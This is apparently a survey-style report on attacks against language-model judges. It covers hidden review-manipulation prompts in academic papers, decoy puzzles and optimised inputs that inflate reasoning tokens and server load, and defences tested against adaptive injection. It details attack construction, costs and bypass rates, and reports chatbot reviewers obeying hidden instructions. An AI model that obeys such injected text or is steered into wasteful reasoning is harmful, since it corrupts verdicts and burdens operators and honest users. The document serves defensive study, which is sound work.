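The true number is probably higher, by an unknown amount. A search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently. Authors can also hide an instruction in the version they submit to a conference, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper online. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, which could mean either that the practice was confined to computer science or that authors elsewhere removed the instructions before posting or publication. A forum's owners could count attempts more accurately because they can keep every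 submission and search those that failed as well as those that passed.

These papers also don't show that the trick worked, because nobody has linked the hidden text to the papers' reviews. Lin tried some of the instructions and found that they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites larger tests in which some AI reviewers were highly vulnerable and others were much more resistant.

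Some authors apologised, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Others defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would not need to benefit the author, and could for instance tell the model to review a different paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took the same view in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). It called hidden requests for a good review scientific misconduct, and compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. It explicitly permitted hidden text that only detects the use of AI.

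The organisers then used that method themselves for ICML 2026, hiding instructions in every submitted paper for language models to include certain telltale phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules on using AI. None of these rejections was a penalty for authors hiding instructions of their own.

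This is also some of the best evidence that prompt injection works outside the laboratory. Hundreds of reviewers gave papers to chatbots they chose themselves, and the chatbots followed instructions hidden in the text. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many chatbots ignored the instructions or how many reviewers noticed the phrases and deleted them. A model may also be more likely to add a harmless phrase than to change its verdict on a paper.

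The NeurIPS conference did the same in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found hidden text in a paper and rejected it, thinking the authors were cheating. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and learning that other reviewers had seen it too. A gate that banned anyone whose answer contained an injection could make a similar mistake, for example by banning an honest newcomer who pasted a quotation from a page where someone else had hidden one.

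## Experiments with decoy problems that lengthen reasoning

All the attacks described so far were meant to win a favourable verdict. Kumar and colleagues also objected to LM judges because a stranger could make them overthink. As evidence, they cited *OverThink*, a paper that they and their co-authors first released in February 2025 and revised in 2026. In its experiments, reasoning models read web pages and other material containing hidden puzzles. The models often generated at least five times as many reasoning tokens as usual, while still answering the user's question. They were acting as assistants to a user, not as judges, so the results apply to gates only indirectly.

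### Why the amount of reasoning depends on the input

An exact-match check does roughly the same small amount of work for any reply, but a reasoning model continues until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning. Training has taught it to go on for longer when a problem seems to need it. In the OverThink tests, OpenAI's o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens for a question on a short encyclopaedia passage and about 1,300 for a murder mystery. This saves owners money on easier questions, but it also gives whoever writes the input some control over the length of the output.

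*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a predictor that estimates how long a model's reasoning will be before the model generates any of it. The researchers made OverThink versions of 100 ordinary questions and found that the predicted lengths showed some promise for telling the OverThink versions from the originals.

A company that builds an assistant on a commercial model pays for the extra reasoning, while the provider pays for it under a flat monthly subscription. Users wait longer in either case, and the attacker only has to post the puzzle once.

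### The attacker's position and aim

In OverThink, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. The attacker can edit something the model will read, such as a wiki page, but can't change the model, its instructions or the user's question. The attacker wants the model's answers to stay normal, because strange answers would reveal the attack.

Call the user's question *q*, the clean outside material *z* and the doctored material *z′*. If R is the number of reasoning tokens and y is the final answer, the attacker looks for a *z′* that

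maximises E[R(q, z′)] while keeping y(q, z′) ≈ y(q, z)

E stands for the average over repeated runs, which matters because a model can spend very different amounts on the same input.

At a gate, the second condition mostly doesn't apply, since an attacker who only wants to run up the bill doesn't need to pass. But the attack is harder to spread, because the attacker has to send a new submission for each verdict, whereas one doctored wiki page can slow down every assistant that reads it.

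### Building the attack

The attacker first chooses a type of puzzle. When Kumar and colleagues compared decoys, Sudoku grids took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while olympiad problems from 2024 took about 8,900.

The token count reflects how many steps the model writes out, whereas human difficulty mostly reflects how hard it is to find the right idea. Most people would find the olympiad problems far harder than a Sudoku, but an olympiad problem can take fewer tokens because its solution may be short once the model has found the approach. Solving a Sudoku requires no deep idea, but the solver tries a digit, runs into a contradiction, goes back and tries another, all of which uses tokens. The other decoy that did well was a Markov decision process (MDP), a textbook exercise in which the solver estimates the value of several states from a few recorded sequences of rewards. It requires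 a lot of arithmetic and little else.

A language model then helps to improve the decoy. A program adds each candidate *d* to some dummy material, runs the target model several times on a dummy question, and gives the candidate the score

Q(d) = E[log R(d)]

where R(d) is the number of reasoning tokens in one run. The logarithm keeps a single freak run from dominating the score. Suppose one decoy takes 8,000 tokens every time, and another takes 1,000 tokens in three runs and 30,000 in the fourth. The second has the higher plain average, at 8,250. On the log scale it scores like a decoy that always takes about 2,300, so the program prefers the steady one. The helper model receives a few high-scoring decoys and writes new variants, with instructions to favour unusual ones so that the search doesn't stall. The program tests these and repeats the process.

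The next problem is that a model that solves a puzzle usually reports the solution. When Kumar and colleagues inserted decoys with no framing, o1's reasoning rose from 922 to 6,110 tokens, but only 40% of its answers were correct and the decoy often appeared in them. They therefore added a pretext for solving the puzzle and leaving almost no trace of it in the answer. The wording of this pretext made a large difference. With one version, the model called the task inappropriate and set it aside. Another version demanded so many calculations that the model wrote that it would skip the details and assume the results agreed, so a more demanding decoy can shorten the reasoning. A less demanding version got the model to do the whole calculation.

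Finally, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read. A "context-agnostic" decoy is a general template that fits any page, while a "context-aware" one ties the puzzle to the page's subject to make it harder to spot and remove. The general template was stronger. Without the automated improvement, it raised o1's reasoning from 751 tokens to 7,313, while the context-aware version raised it to 1,711.

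Improving the decoy helped mainly when it was combined with the template. The template alone made o1's reasoning 9.7 times as long, an improved decoy alone made it 1.5 times as long, and the two together made it 18.1 times as long. These comparisons used only five questions, so the ratios are uncertain. In a similar small test, decoys improved on o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, a slightly larger effect than that of decoys improved on DeepSeek-R1 itself. An attacker may therefore not need to experiment on the target model.

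### How much the reasoning grew

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested the general template on nine models, using 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD and 150 from MuSR. FreshQA contains questions about real-world facts, and the model receives long Wikipedia articles to answer from. SQuAD's questions are about short Wikipedia passages, averaging about 118 tokens. MuSR's questions require deduction from stories of several hundred words, including murder mysteries. The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with the decoy.

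| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 650 → 4,920 (8×) |
| o4-mini | 390 → 3,680 (9×) | 100 → 3,310 (36×) | 390 → 3,710 (10×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
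| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 970 → 10,900 (11×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The largest increase on MuSR was 12-fold, from 290 to 3,530 tokens, for o4-mini on questions about where characters would look for an object. The original table's multiples for o4-mini on FreshQA and SQuAD only make sense if its normal token counts for the two datasets are swapped, so they are swapped here.

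Some passages of the paper give the maximum for FreshQA as 18 instead of 13. The higher figure comes from the five-question test of the improved decoy on o1, where the average reached 13,555 tokens. The 13 comes from the larger experiment with a fixed template, so it is the better guide to what a low-effort attack achieves.

The decoys usually had little effect on accuracy. On SQuAD, o1 answered every question correctly with and without them. The largest drops were from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries and from 100% to 90% for Grok on SQuAD. Very few answers mentioned the puzzle, so a user would mainly notice the delay. When Kumar and colleagues gave ChatGPT a document about Mars landings and asked who had landed there first, it took 11 seconds to reply that nobody had. With a decoy in the document, it gave the same reply after 93 seconds.

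This delay could also help someone attacking a gate. The forum may hide its judge's reasoning, but a newcomer can time the verdicts to find out which decoys lengthen it.

Puzzles inside pictures had a weaker effect. The experimenters added irrelevant labels, comparisons and text in other languages to images of everyday things, then asked GPT-5 simple questions about the images. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 2.7 times, although token use for one picture of an apple rose from 576 to 1,664, or 2.9 times. For coding agents, which use a model to write software, the experimenters put decoys in code, README files and "skill" files that explain how to do a type of task. Reasoning rose by up to 17 times as the agents built small Python programs such as a blackjack game. The agents sometimes wrote a script to solve the puzzle instead of working through it, which probably used fewer tokens.

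### Large multiples and small baselines

The 46-fold increase looks far more alarming than the sixfold one, but o1 generated slightly fewer tokens under attack on SQuAD (7,440) than on the murder mysteries (7,710). The decoy took roughly the same effort in both cases. What differed was the work that the question needed anyway. If a question normally takes B tokens and a decoy adds D, the amplification is

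(B + D) / B = 1 + D/B

With D at 7,000, the multiple is about 45 for a question that normally takes 160 tokens and about 6 for one that takes 1,300. A judge that checks a sentence against a reference answer has an easy task and probably a small B, so even an ordinary decoy could produce a large multiple. D matters more to the owner than the multiple does, because it determines the extra charge in the cost formula.

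With OpenAI's reasoning effort setting on low, a decoy raised o1's average from 345 to 4,940 tokens, or 14.3 times as many. On high, the average rose from 806 to 10,176, or 12.6 times as many. The proportional increase was therefore larger at low effort, but o1 still used less than half as many tokens with the decoy as it did at high effort.

In practice D varies. DeepSeek-R1 generated more than 4,000 extra tokens on SQuAD but only about 330 on the murder mysteries, so it seems to have mostly ignored the decoy in a story. The fiction forum might therefore be less vulnerable with DeepSeek-R1 as its judge, but Grok generated almost 10,000 extra tokens on the same stories.

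### Newer models and other attacks

The revised paper also includes a comparison of model generations, in which newer models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens under attack as older ones. The price per token has also risen sharply, and the two increases multiply. If the price had doubled, a decoy that used to cost the owner one cent could now cost 4.6 cents.

The 2.3 is a maximum, though, and newer models don't always do worse. GPT-5 came out after o1 but used about half as many tokens under attack on FreshQA. Later models may also recognise a decoy whose wording has become familiar. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested OverThink's fixed template on mathematics and programming problems. On one set of short programming tasks, o3-mini went from 822 to 9,096 tokens, but the larger o3 went only from 757 to 787. Two smaller open models did solve the decoy, but their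 accuracy dropped sharply. On a harder programming test, QwQ-32B fell from 66.7% to 15.3% correct and Qwen3-32B from 64.7% to 15.3%.

Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they had a reason to make OverThink look weak, and they tried only one template without adapting it to the problems. Their own method replaces some letters of the text with number codes that the model has to decode before it can understand the request. This raised o3's token use from 757 to 1,928 without reducing its accuracy. The increase is modest, but the model can't skip the decoding as irrelevant, because the codes are part of the text it has to process. A gate's owner can use ordinary code to reject answers written in number codes, since no honest newcomer would write one that way.

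A decoy can also be a contradiction within a document that the model retrieves. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) added one document per question to the collection that an assistant searches. Each document contains an official-sounding statement about how many of several claims are true, along with evidence that supports a different number. The model repeatedly tries to reconcile the two. Across five commercial models and two sets of 200 questions, average reasoning length rose by between 5.3 and 24.7 times. A program had also searched for rewrites of the documents that lengthened the reasoning, as in the optimised attacks. Accuracy went up for every model, perhaps because the added documents had to contain relevant facts for the assistant to find them.

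This version may work better against a gate than a Sudoku does, because a judge is supposed to look for contradictions between a reply and the reference answer. A reply that contradicts itself gives the judge more of the same work. Nobody seems to have tried this version on a judge.

The multiples reported in *CODE* also depend heavily on the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 went from 383 tokens to 7,996 on one set of questions, about 21 times as many. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 1,549 to 10,721, only 6.9 times as many, although it generated more tokens under attack and more extra tokens. The multiples also depend on the method of averaging. For GPT-5.1, the average rose from 447 to 3,376 tokens, or 7.5 times, but *CODE* also reports a multiple of 13.2 for individual tasks. An average of separate multiples gives a lot of weight to questions that originally took very few tokens. If one question goes from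 100 tokens to 5,000 and another from 2,000 to 6,000, the multiples are 50 and 3, with an average of 26.5, but the total, which determines the owner's bill, has risen only 5.2 times.

### Decoys in front of a judge

The experiment closest to a gate's task is in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025). They gave judge models two responses to compare and hid an unrelated task in the material, along with an instruction to base the verdict on it. They wanted to cause wrong verdicts, but they also counted tokens, including those in the final answer.

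| Judge | No attack | Simple arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Programming problem | Command without a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 889 | 936 | 976 | 1,046 | 498 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 933 | 1,686 | 4,917 | 5,793 | 519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 643 | 549 | 1,281 | 1,094 | 846 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 2,798 | 4,413 | 7,356 | 2,451 | 797 |

With the programming problem, DeepSeek-R1 generated about six times as many tokens, and its share of correct verdicts fell from 70.5% to under 1%. The command without a task reduced that share almost as much, to 2.6%, but it shortened the output. An attacker who only wants to gain access therefore has no reason to include a problem, but one who also wants to lengthen the output can do both with a single text.

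Across all the tasks in the Amazon study, the difficulty of the decoy had little effect on how far accuracy fell, but it had more effect on the length of the reasoning. Simple arithmetic lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts as much as the programming problem did, but led the model to generate less than a third as many tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was barely affected as a judge. Its accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher, compared with 85% normally, and its output grew by at most 18%. In OverThink, Claude 3.7 generated 20 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD. The two experiments used different decoys, and the open demand to change the verdict may have made the text given to the judge easier to recognise as an attack. Even so, an increase measured on an assistant can't be assumed to hold for a judge built on the same model.

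If the forum's judge behaved like DeepSeek-R1, the programming problem would add about 4,900 output tokens. At the prices used earlier, that would add almost $0.05 to a verdict that normally costs $0.004. The attacker would also have to fit the problem into the reply. OverThink's template adds about 330 input tokens for most models, probably around a thousand characters, so a 300-character limit would cut it short. A simple arithmetic problem would fit easily, and problems of that kind raised DeepSeek-R1's output by 80%.

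## Experiments with optimized inputs and server load

OverThink's decoys were mostly puzzles already known to be laborious. Other researchers have used programs to search for inputs that require a lot of computation, and some have measured how much these inputs slow a server down for its other users. The idea is older than language models. A hash table, a common way of storing data for quick lookup, normally takes about *n* steps to store *n* items, but it takes on the order of *n*² steps if an attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach called this an algorithmic complexity attack, in which a modest amount of data forces a program into its worst case.

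Shumailov et al. applied the idea to neural networks in 2021 with "sponge examples", inputs that take a lot of time and energy to process. One of their methods was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of inputs, keeps the ones that take the most time or energy, and repeats. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites slowdowns of up to 6,000 times in a real translation service. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attacks on translation models used tiny changes to the input to delay the token that ends the output. Most attacks on reasoning models similarly aim to make the output longer.

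### ReasoningBomb

Searching for inputs that make a model reason for longer gets slower as the attack improves, because each trial takes more time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, timed a 32-billion-parameter model on seven prompts of increasing strength, and the time per prompt rose from 23 to 191 seconds. To avoid this wait, they had an open model process each prompt without generating anything, and a small network estimated from the model's internal state how long its reasoning would be. The estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds. It put two unfamiliar prompts in the right order only 71% of the time, but this was accurate enough to guide the training.

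Liu and colleagues used these estimates to train another reasoning model to write short puzzles. The model's reward was higher for puzzles with a longer predicted reasoning time and zero for puzzles over a set length. It also received a bonus for variety, because without one it wrote almost the same puzzle every time, and a server can skip some of the work on repeated prompts. A penalty kept the puzzles close to ordinary language.

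They tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Eight of the ten were reasoning models, and these generated an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens per puzzle, about 16 times the 1,222 they generated for simple factual questions. The paper's summary gives six to seven times as many, because its figure for normal use also includes harder trick questions.

Much of this effect comes from setting a hard problem. Unoptimised questions from a 2024 mathematics competition took 12,338 reasoning tokens. When Liu and colleagues asked an ordinary language model to write difficult puzzles, the ten victim models generated 13,904 tokens on average, including their final answers. The trained attacker raised this average by 35%, to 18,759. Someone without the equipment to train an attacker could therefore produce most of the effect by copying a competition problem.

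The averages also conceal large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 24,701 tokens per puzzle and GPT-5 only 6,783.

For a gate, the length of the puzzles may matter more than the extra 35%. The shortest set averaged 60 tokens, or roughly 300 characters, and still produced 17,096 tokens of output. OverThink's template needed about a thousand characters. Liu and colleagues report an amplification of 287 for the short puzzles, but this is output tokens divided by input tokens, so it can't be compared with multiples that divide token use under attack by normal token use.

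### Other ways to find costly inputs

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for texts that produce long outputs by querying the target model itself. The program needs only the length of each output. There are far too many word combinations to try one by one, so it adjusts a short list of numbers, converts the list into a 20-token text, submits the text and favours the lists that led to longer outputs. The texts it finds are hard to understand.

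This search is cheap. On all eight models tested, it reached the experiment's limit of 4,096 output tokens after using between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. By the paper's estimates, that cost about $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1 and $0.44 for an OpenAI model. The slides for Li, Wang and colleagues' 2026 conference talk on *ThinkTrap* give a typical range of $0.10 to $0.50. However, 4,096 tokens is not a long output for a reasoning model, which may use three times as many on a competition problem. The texts also worked poorly on unrelated models, where most outputs stayed below 800 tokens, but they often worked on models trained on the same collection of DeepSeek-R1 examples.

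The genetic algorithm in *Inducing Overthink* produces text that is easier to read. It treats a mathematics problem as a list of premises followed by a question, then swaps, deletes and adds parts until they no longer fit together. Earlier research had found that reasoning models tend to repeat themselves without making progress when a problem lacks necessary information. The algorithm scores each variant by the length of the resulting reasoning and the number of hesitations and self-corrections in it. An attacker at a gate couldn't see the judge's reasoning to score variants this way, but Wang and colleagues found that problems evolved on a small open model also worked on large commercial ones. The largest increase in length was 26.1 times, on a set of high-school mathematics problems.

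ExtendAttack, which replaces some letters with number codes, needs no search, because a simple program can encode any question. On hard problems, it can add many tokens even though the proportional increase is small. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, o3's token use on competition mathematics rose 1.5-fold, from 7,407 to 11,041. That added about 3,600 tokens, three times as many as the attack added on short programming tasks, where token use rose 2.5-fold.

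*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which searches for a short prefix that leads the model to express self-doubt from the start. With full access to a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack raised average output on school arithmetic from 424 to 13,346 tokens, a factor of 31.5. On the larger QwQ-32B, the factor was only 3.3. A second version works without the model's weights, but its objective still depends on the output tokens' probabilities, which a gate's operator has no reason to reveal.

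| Method | What the attacker needs | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | An open model and the means to train an attacker | Short, fluent puzzle |
| ThinkTrap | Many queries to the target and the length of each output | 20 tokens that make little sense |
| Genetic algorithm | A model whose reasoning is visible, which may be a small stand-in | Readable sentences that don't fit together |
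| ExtendAttack | A program that encodes letters | Ordinary question with visible number codes |
| Chatter Attack | The model's weights, or its output probabilities | Short prefix before an ordinary question |

### How long outputs delay other users

If the forum ran its judge on its own graphics processors, a long output would delay other newcomers instead of adding to a bill. The processors keep intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory, so a request uses more memory the longer it runs. A server can process several requests at once, but when its memory is full, new requests have to wait or fail.

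A standard result from queueing theory shows why a few long requests do so much harm. Suppose a server handles one verdict at a time and replies arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. If *S* is the time that one verdict takes and E stands for the average, the average wait before the server starts on a reply is

λ × E[*S*²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[*S*]))

Because *S* is squared, rare but very long verdicts can account for most of the wait. With six replies a minute and 3 seconds per verdict, a new reply waits 0.6 seconds on average. If one verdict in a hundred takes 190 seconds (19,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second), the average wait rises to 36 seconds. The server is still idle about half the time, so an owner who monitored only how busy it was might not notice the problem.

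Liu and colleagues simulated a server of this kind, with one model spread over eight processors and requests handled in order of arrival. They replaced some of 100 simple factual questions with ReasoningBomb puzzles. When 10% of the requests were puzzles and outputs could run to about 32,000 tokens, the puzzles took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of factual questions the server answered fell from 8.5 to 4.3 a minute. A single puzzle among the 100 requests took up 20.7% of the computing time.

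The results for 10% are not quite consistent. If puzzles took 64% of the time, honest answers per minute should have fallen by 64%, not 50%, unless the remaining honest questions happened to be quick. That is possible in such a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The ThinkTrap experiment used a real server and had a larger effect. Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards from 2018 and sent it ten hostile prompts a minute, allowing outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so some 40 were soon running at once. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had doubled to 8 gigabytes and many requests began to fail. Li and colleagues report that throughput fell to as little as 1% of its original level and that latency rose by up to 100 times. It isn't clear which machine these two figures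 come from, because in the paper's introduction they are given for a server with 16 Ascend processors.

Miao and colleagues found a much smaller effect on a more modern server running software designed to handle many requests at once. When they sent 20 requests a minute, two of them hostile, the delay before the first token of a response roughly doubled or tripled. Their hostile prompts arrived at only a fifth of ThinkTrap's rate, and their hardware was better. A small forum with an old graphics card might fare more like the ThinkTrap server.

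Ordinary demand can also overload a reasoning model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention in their survey that when DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need led to disruptions.

### From these experiments to an LM judge

In most of these experiments, the attacker's text was all or part of the user's request, and the model tried to answer it. The forum's judge grades the text instead, which makes some things easier for an attacker and others harder.

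As with OverThink's decoys, the main advantage for an attacker is that the model's answer doesn't have to stay correct. Under Chatter Attack, the model often reaches its output limit before giving a valid answer, and on one set of mathematics problems the share of correct answers fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. This would be a drawback when attacking an assistant, because its user would complain, but not when attacking a gate.

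A short answer field is less of an obstacle for ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb than for OverThink. ThinkTrap's texts are 20 tokens long, and many of the shortest ReasoningBomb puzzles would fit into 300 characters.

The judge's fixed task is a bigger obstacle. A puzzle takes thousands of tokens only if the model tries to solve it, and a judge asked whether a reply explains an unreliable narrator can reject a logic puzzle as irrelevant. The attack also requires a judge that reasons before answering. *SLMJury* (2026) tested judges that compared answers with a reference and had only ten tokens for a one-word verdict. An attack could barely lengthen the output of such a judge, although models that always reason first used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict.

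Searching through the gate would also be slow. ThinkTrap needs the length of each output, and a newcomer at the forum could only estimate this from the delay, which also depends on how busy the server is. At 300 tokens per verdict, a search that used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would take roughly 30 to 330 submissions, or fewer if the outputs grew longer during the search. But the forum would pay for those tokens, so the search itself would cost the attacker very little.

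There is little direct evidence on how these advantages and obstacles balance out. In the Amazon study of judges that compare two responses, a decoy made DeepSeek-R1 generate about six times as many tokens but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check whether an AI agent's actions are safe. Six earlier attacks, including OverThink, ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb, lengthened one judge's reasoning by only 11% to 20%, whereas text fitted to the judges' own task lengthened it 13 to 63 times. This suggests that unrelated puzzles may have little effect on a judge that is still vulnerable to text fitted to its task.

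No published experiment seems to have measured overthinking in a judge that grades a stranger's answer against a reference answer, which is the main gap in the evidence on overthinking attacks against gates. Grading one sentence is a narrower task than assessing an agent's actions, so an attack could add fewer tokens. However, if the judge's normal verdict is short, even a small increase would be a large multiple of it.

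### Forty replies at once

Suppose the forum runs its own judge on a server that generates up to four verdicts at a time, each at 100 tokens a second. A popular site links to the forum, and 40 replies arrive at once. A normal verdict takes 300 tokens, or 3 seconds, so the server would judge 40 honest replies in 30 seconds.

The table shows what would happen if four of the 40 replies were hostile, came first in the queue, and lengthened the judge's output by the multiples found for safety judges. Those multiples may not apply to the forum, so the rows only illustrate a possible range.

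| Increase in output | Time per hostile reply | First honest reply starts after | Last honest verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 13 times | 39 seconds | 39 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 63 times | 189 seconds | 189 seconds | 216 seconds |

If the hostile replies were last in the queue, they wouldn't delay any of the 36 honest newcomers. But an attacker who keeps sending replies doesn't depend on the order. The average number of verdicts in progress equals the submissions per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. Keeping all four places occupied would take 80 ordinary replies a minute, about six that take 39 seconds each, or between one and two that take 189 seconds each. A rate limit designed to stop floods could easily miss two submissions a minute.

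If the forum instead rented a model from a large provider, a few long verdicts would hardly slow the provider's machines, but the forum would pay for them. At the prices used earlier, a verdict 63 times the normal length would cost about $0.19 instead of $0.004. The slow stream that could block the forum's own server, about 1,800 submissions a day, would add roughly $350 to the daily bill. Honest newcomers might still have to wait, because providers commonly limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute.

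## Tests of protections for an LM judge

Researchers have tested far more protections on assistants and agents than on judges. In April 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues wrote that little research was dedicated to the robustness of LM judges. The existing tests still help a forum's owners, partly because they show which protections turn away honest newcomers.

### Labels around the answer

The protection that takes the least compute is to mark where the newcomer's reply begins and ends, and to tell the judge that everything in between is material to grade. This adds only a few input tokens, but it isn't enough alone. Shi and colleagues put a labelled heading above each answer in their judges' input, and answers containing JudgeDeceiver's strings still won about 90% of comparisons. Warnings have limits too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* reports that persuasive language kept inflating scores even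 when the judge's instructions were written to counter it.

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) tested a setup closer to the forum's in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*. Their judge received a question, the reference answer and a submitted answer, each in quotation marks, and had to output 1 or 0. They studied "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows the question but not the reference answer. Plain overrides seemed to work poorly on modern models in early trials, for which they give no figures, so they submitted a slightly reworded version of the question as the answer. Across 600 questions from six datasets, GPT-4o accepted this 95.8% of the time and o1 99.8%.

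The grading instructions probably explain much of this. The judge had to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question", and a reworded question does align with it. Requiring agreement with the reference answer might have given a much lower rate. But a forum owner could easily write an instruction like the original one, and a few trial submissions would reveal the problem.

To detect attacks, Liu and colleagues run the judge a second time with a false reference answer, such as "Penguin" for a question about a singer's backing group. A correct answer should pass the first check and fail the second. If a submission passes both, the system reports an attack, because the verdict evidently doesn't depend on the reference answer. The table gives the results for six judges. The third column is approximate because it is calculated from the published scores.

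| Judge | Attacks passed, one check | Attacks passed, both checks | Correct answers accepted, one check | Correct answers accepted, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | under 1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 1% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.2% | 3% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 43% | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 12% | 89.3% | 20.2% |

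The second check works well with the stronger judges. With Llama-3.1-8B, it would reject four in five honest newcomers, partly because that model sometimes returned no usable verdict.

The test also somewhat favored the method. The second prompt explicitly told the judge to output 1 for a rephrased question, so Liu and colleagues had fitted it to the one attack they measured. The second check should also catch an injection that forces a pass whatever the reference answer is. However, an attacker who knew about the check could write an injection that forces a pass only when the reference answer suits the question, which "Penguin" would not. Using a plausible false answer instead would make this harder.

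### Detectors

A detector examines the reply before the judge does. Perplexity detection flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a windowed version scores the text piece by piece to make a short stretch of gibberish easier to detect. Known-answer detection gives a model a small task with a known result alongside the suspect text. If the model fails to produce that result, the text has probably diverted it from the task.

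Shi and colleagues tested all three protections against JudgeDeceiver and found them insufficient. The attack's search already favours natural-looking strings, and in their test on a single question this preference lowered the success rate only from 98% to 97%.

Perplexity checks can also make models refuse many ordinary queries. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 11 defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden output from a model) on six open models. With the perplexity check, the models fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary user queries, compared with 2% to 3% without it. The check reduced the share of unsafe queries that the models accepted by only 3.5 percentage points at most, because those queries were in ordinary English and there was little for it to detect. The paper still recommends the check as a default for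 general-purpose assistants, because it is fast and barely affects accuracy on reasoning tests. For a forum whose newcomers write short, informal replies, the refusals would matter more than those advantages.

### Why attackers should know the defence

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the ways to phrase an injection. A test with a fixed list of phrasings would show a 10% miss rate. An attacker who can try 20 independent phrasings would have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one past the detector. The attacker can also learn from the failures, which makes later phrasings better than random ones.

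*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences in this way. Across 13 datasets, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, had to answer questions about documents, summarise reports or complete code. The injected text was meant to make the model add something to its output, such as a phishing link, an advertisement or a false error message.

The fixed attack combined several well-known tricks. In the adaptive attack, a second language model rewrote the injected text using ten strategies, such as disguising it as an editorial note, and submitted the variants to the defended system. If all of them failed, it revised them, making a text subtler if the defence had caught it and more commanding if the target model had ignored it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The task score measures performance with no attack, from 0 to 1.

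| Defence | Method | Task score | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspect text | 0.74 | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspect text | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspect text | 0.63 | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | Retrained model | 0.58 | 7% | 21% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |
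| PromptGuard | Detector | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
| AttentionTracker | Detector | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer appears to work very well against the fixed attack but hardly at all against the adaptive one. PromptGuard and PIGuard let no attacks through when Geng and colleagues ran them on two older collections of injections, but those results would have badly misled an owner who relied on them. AttentionTracker stopped almost every attack because it blocked almost everything, and on several datasets the task score was zero even with no attacker present.

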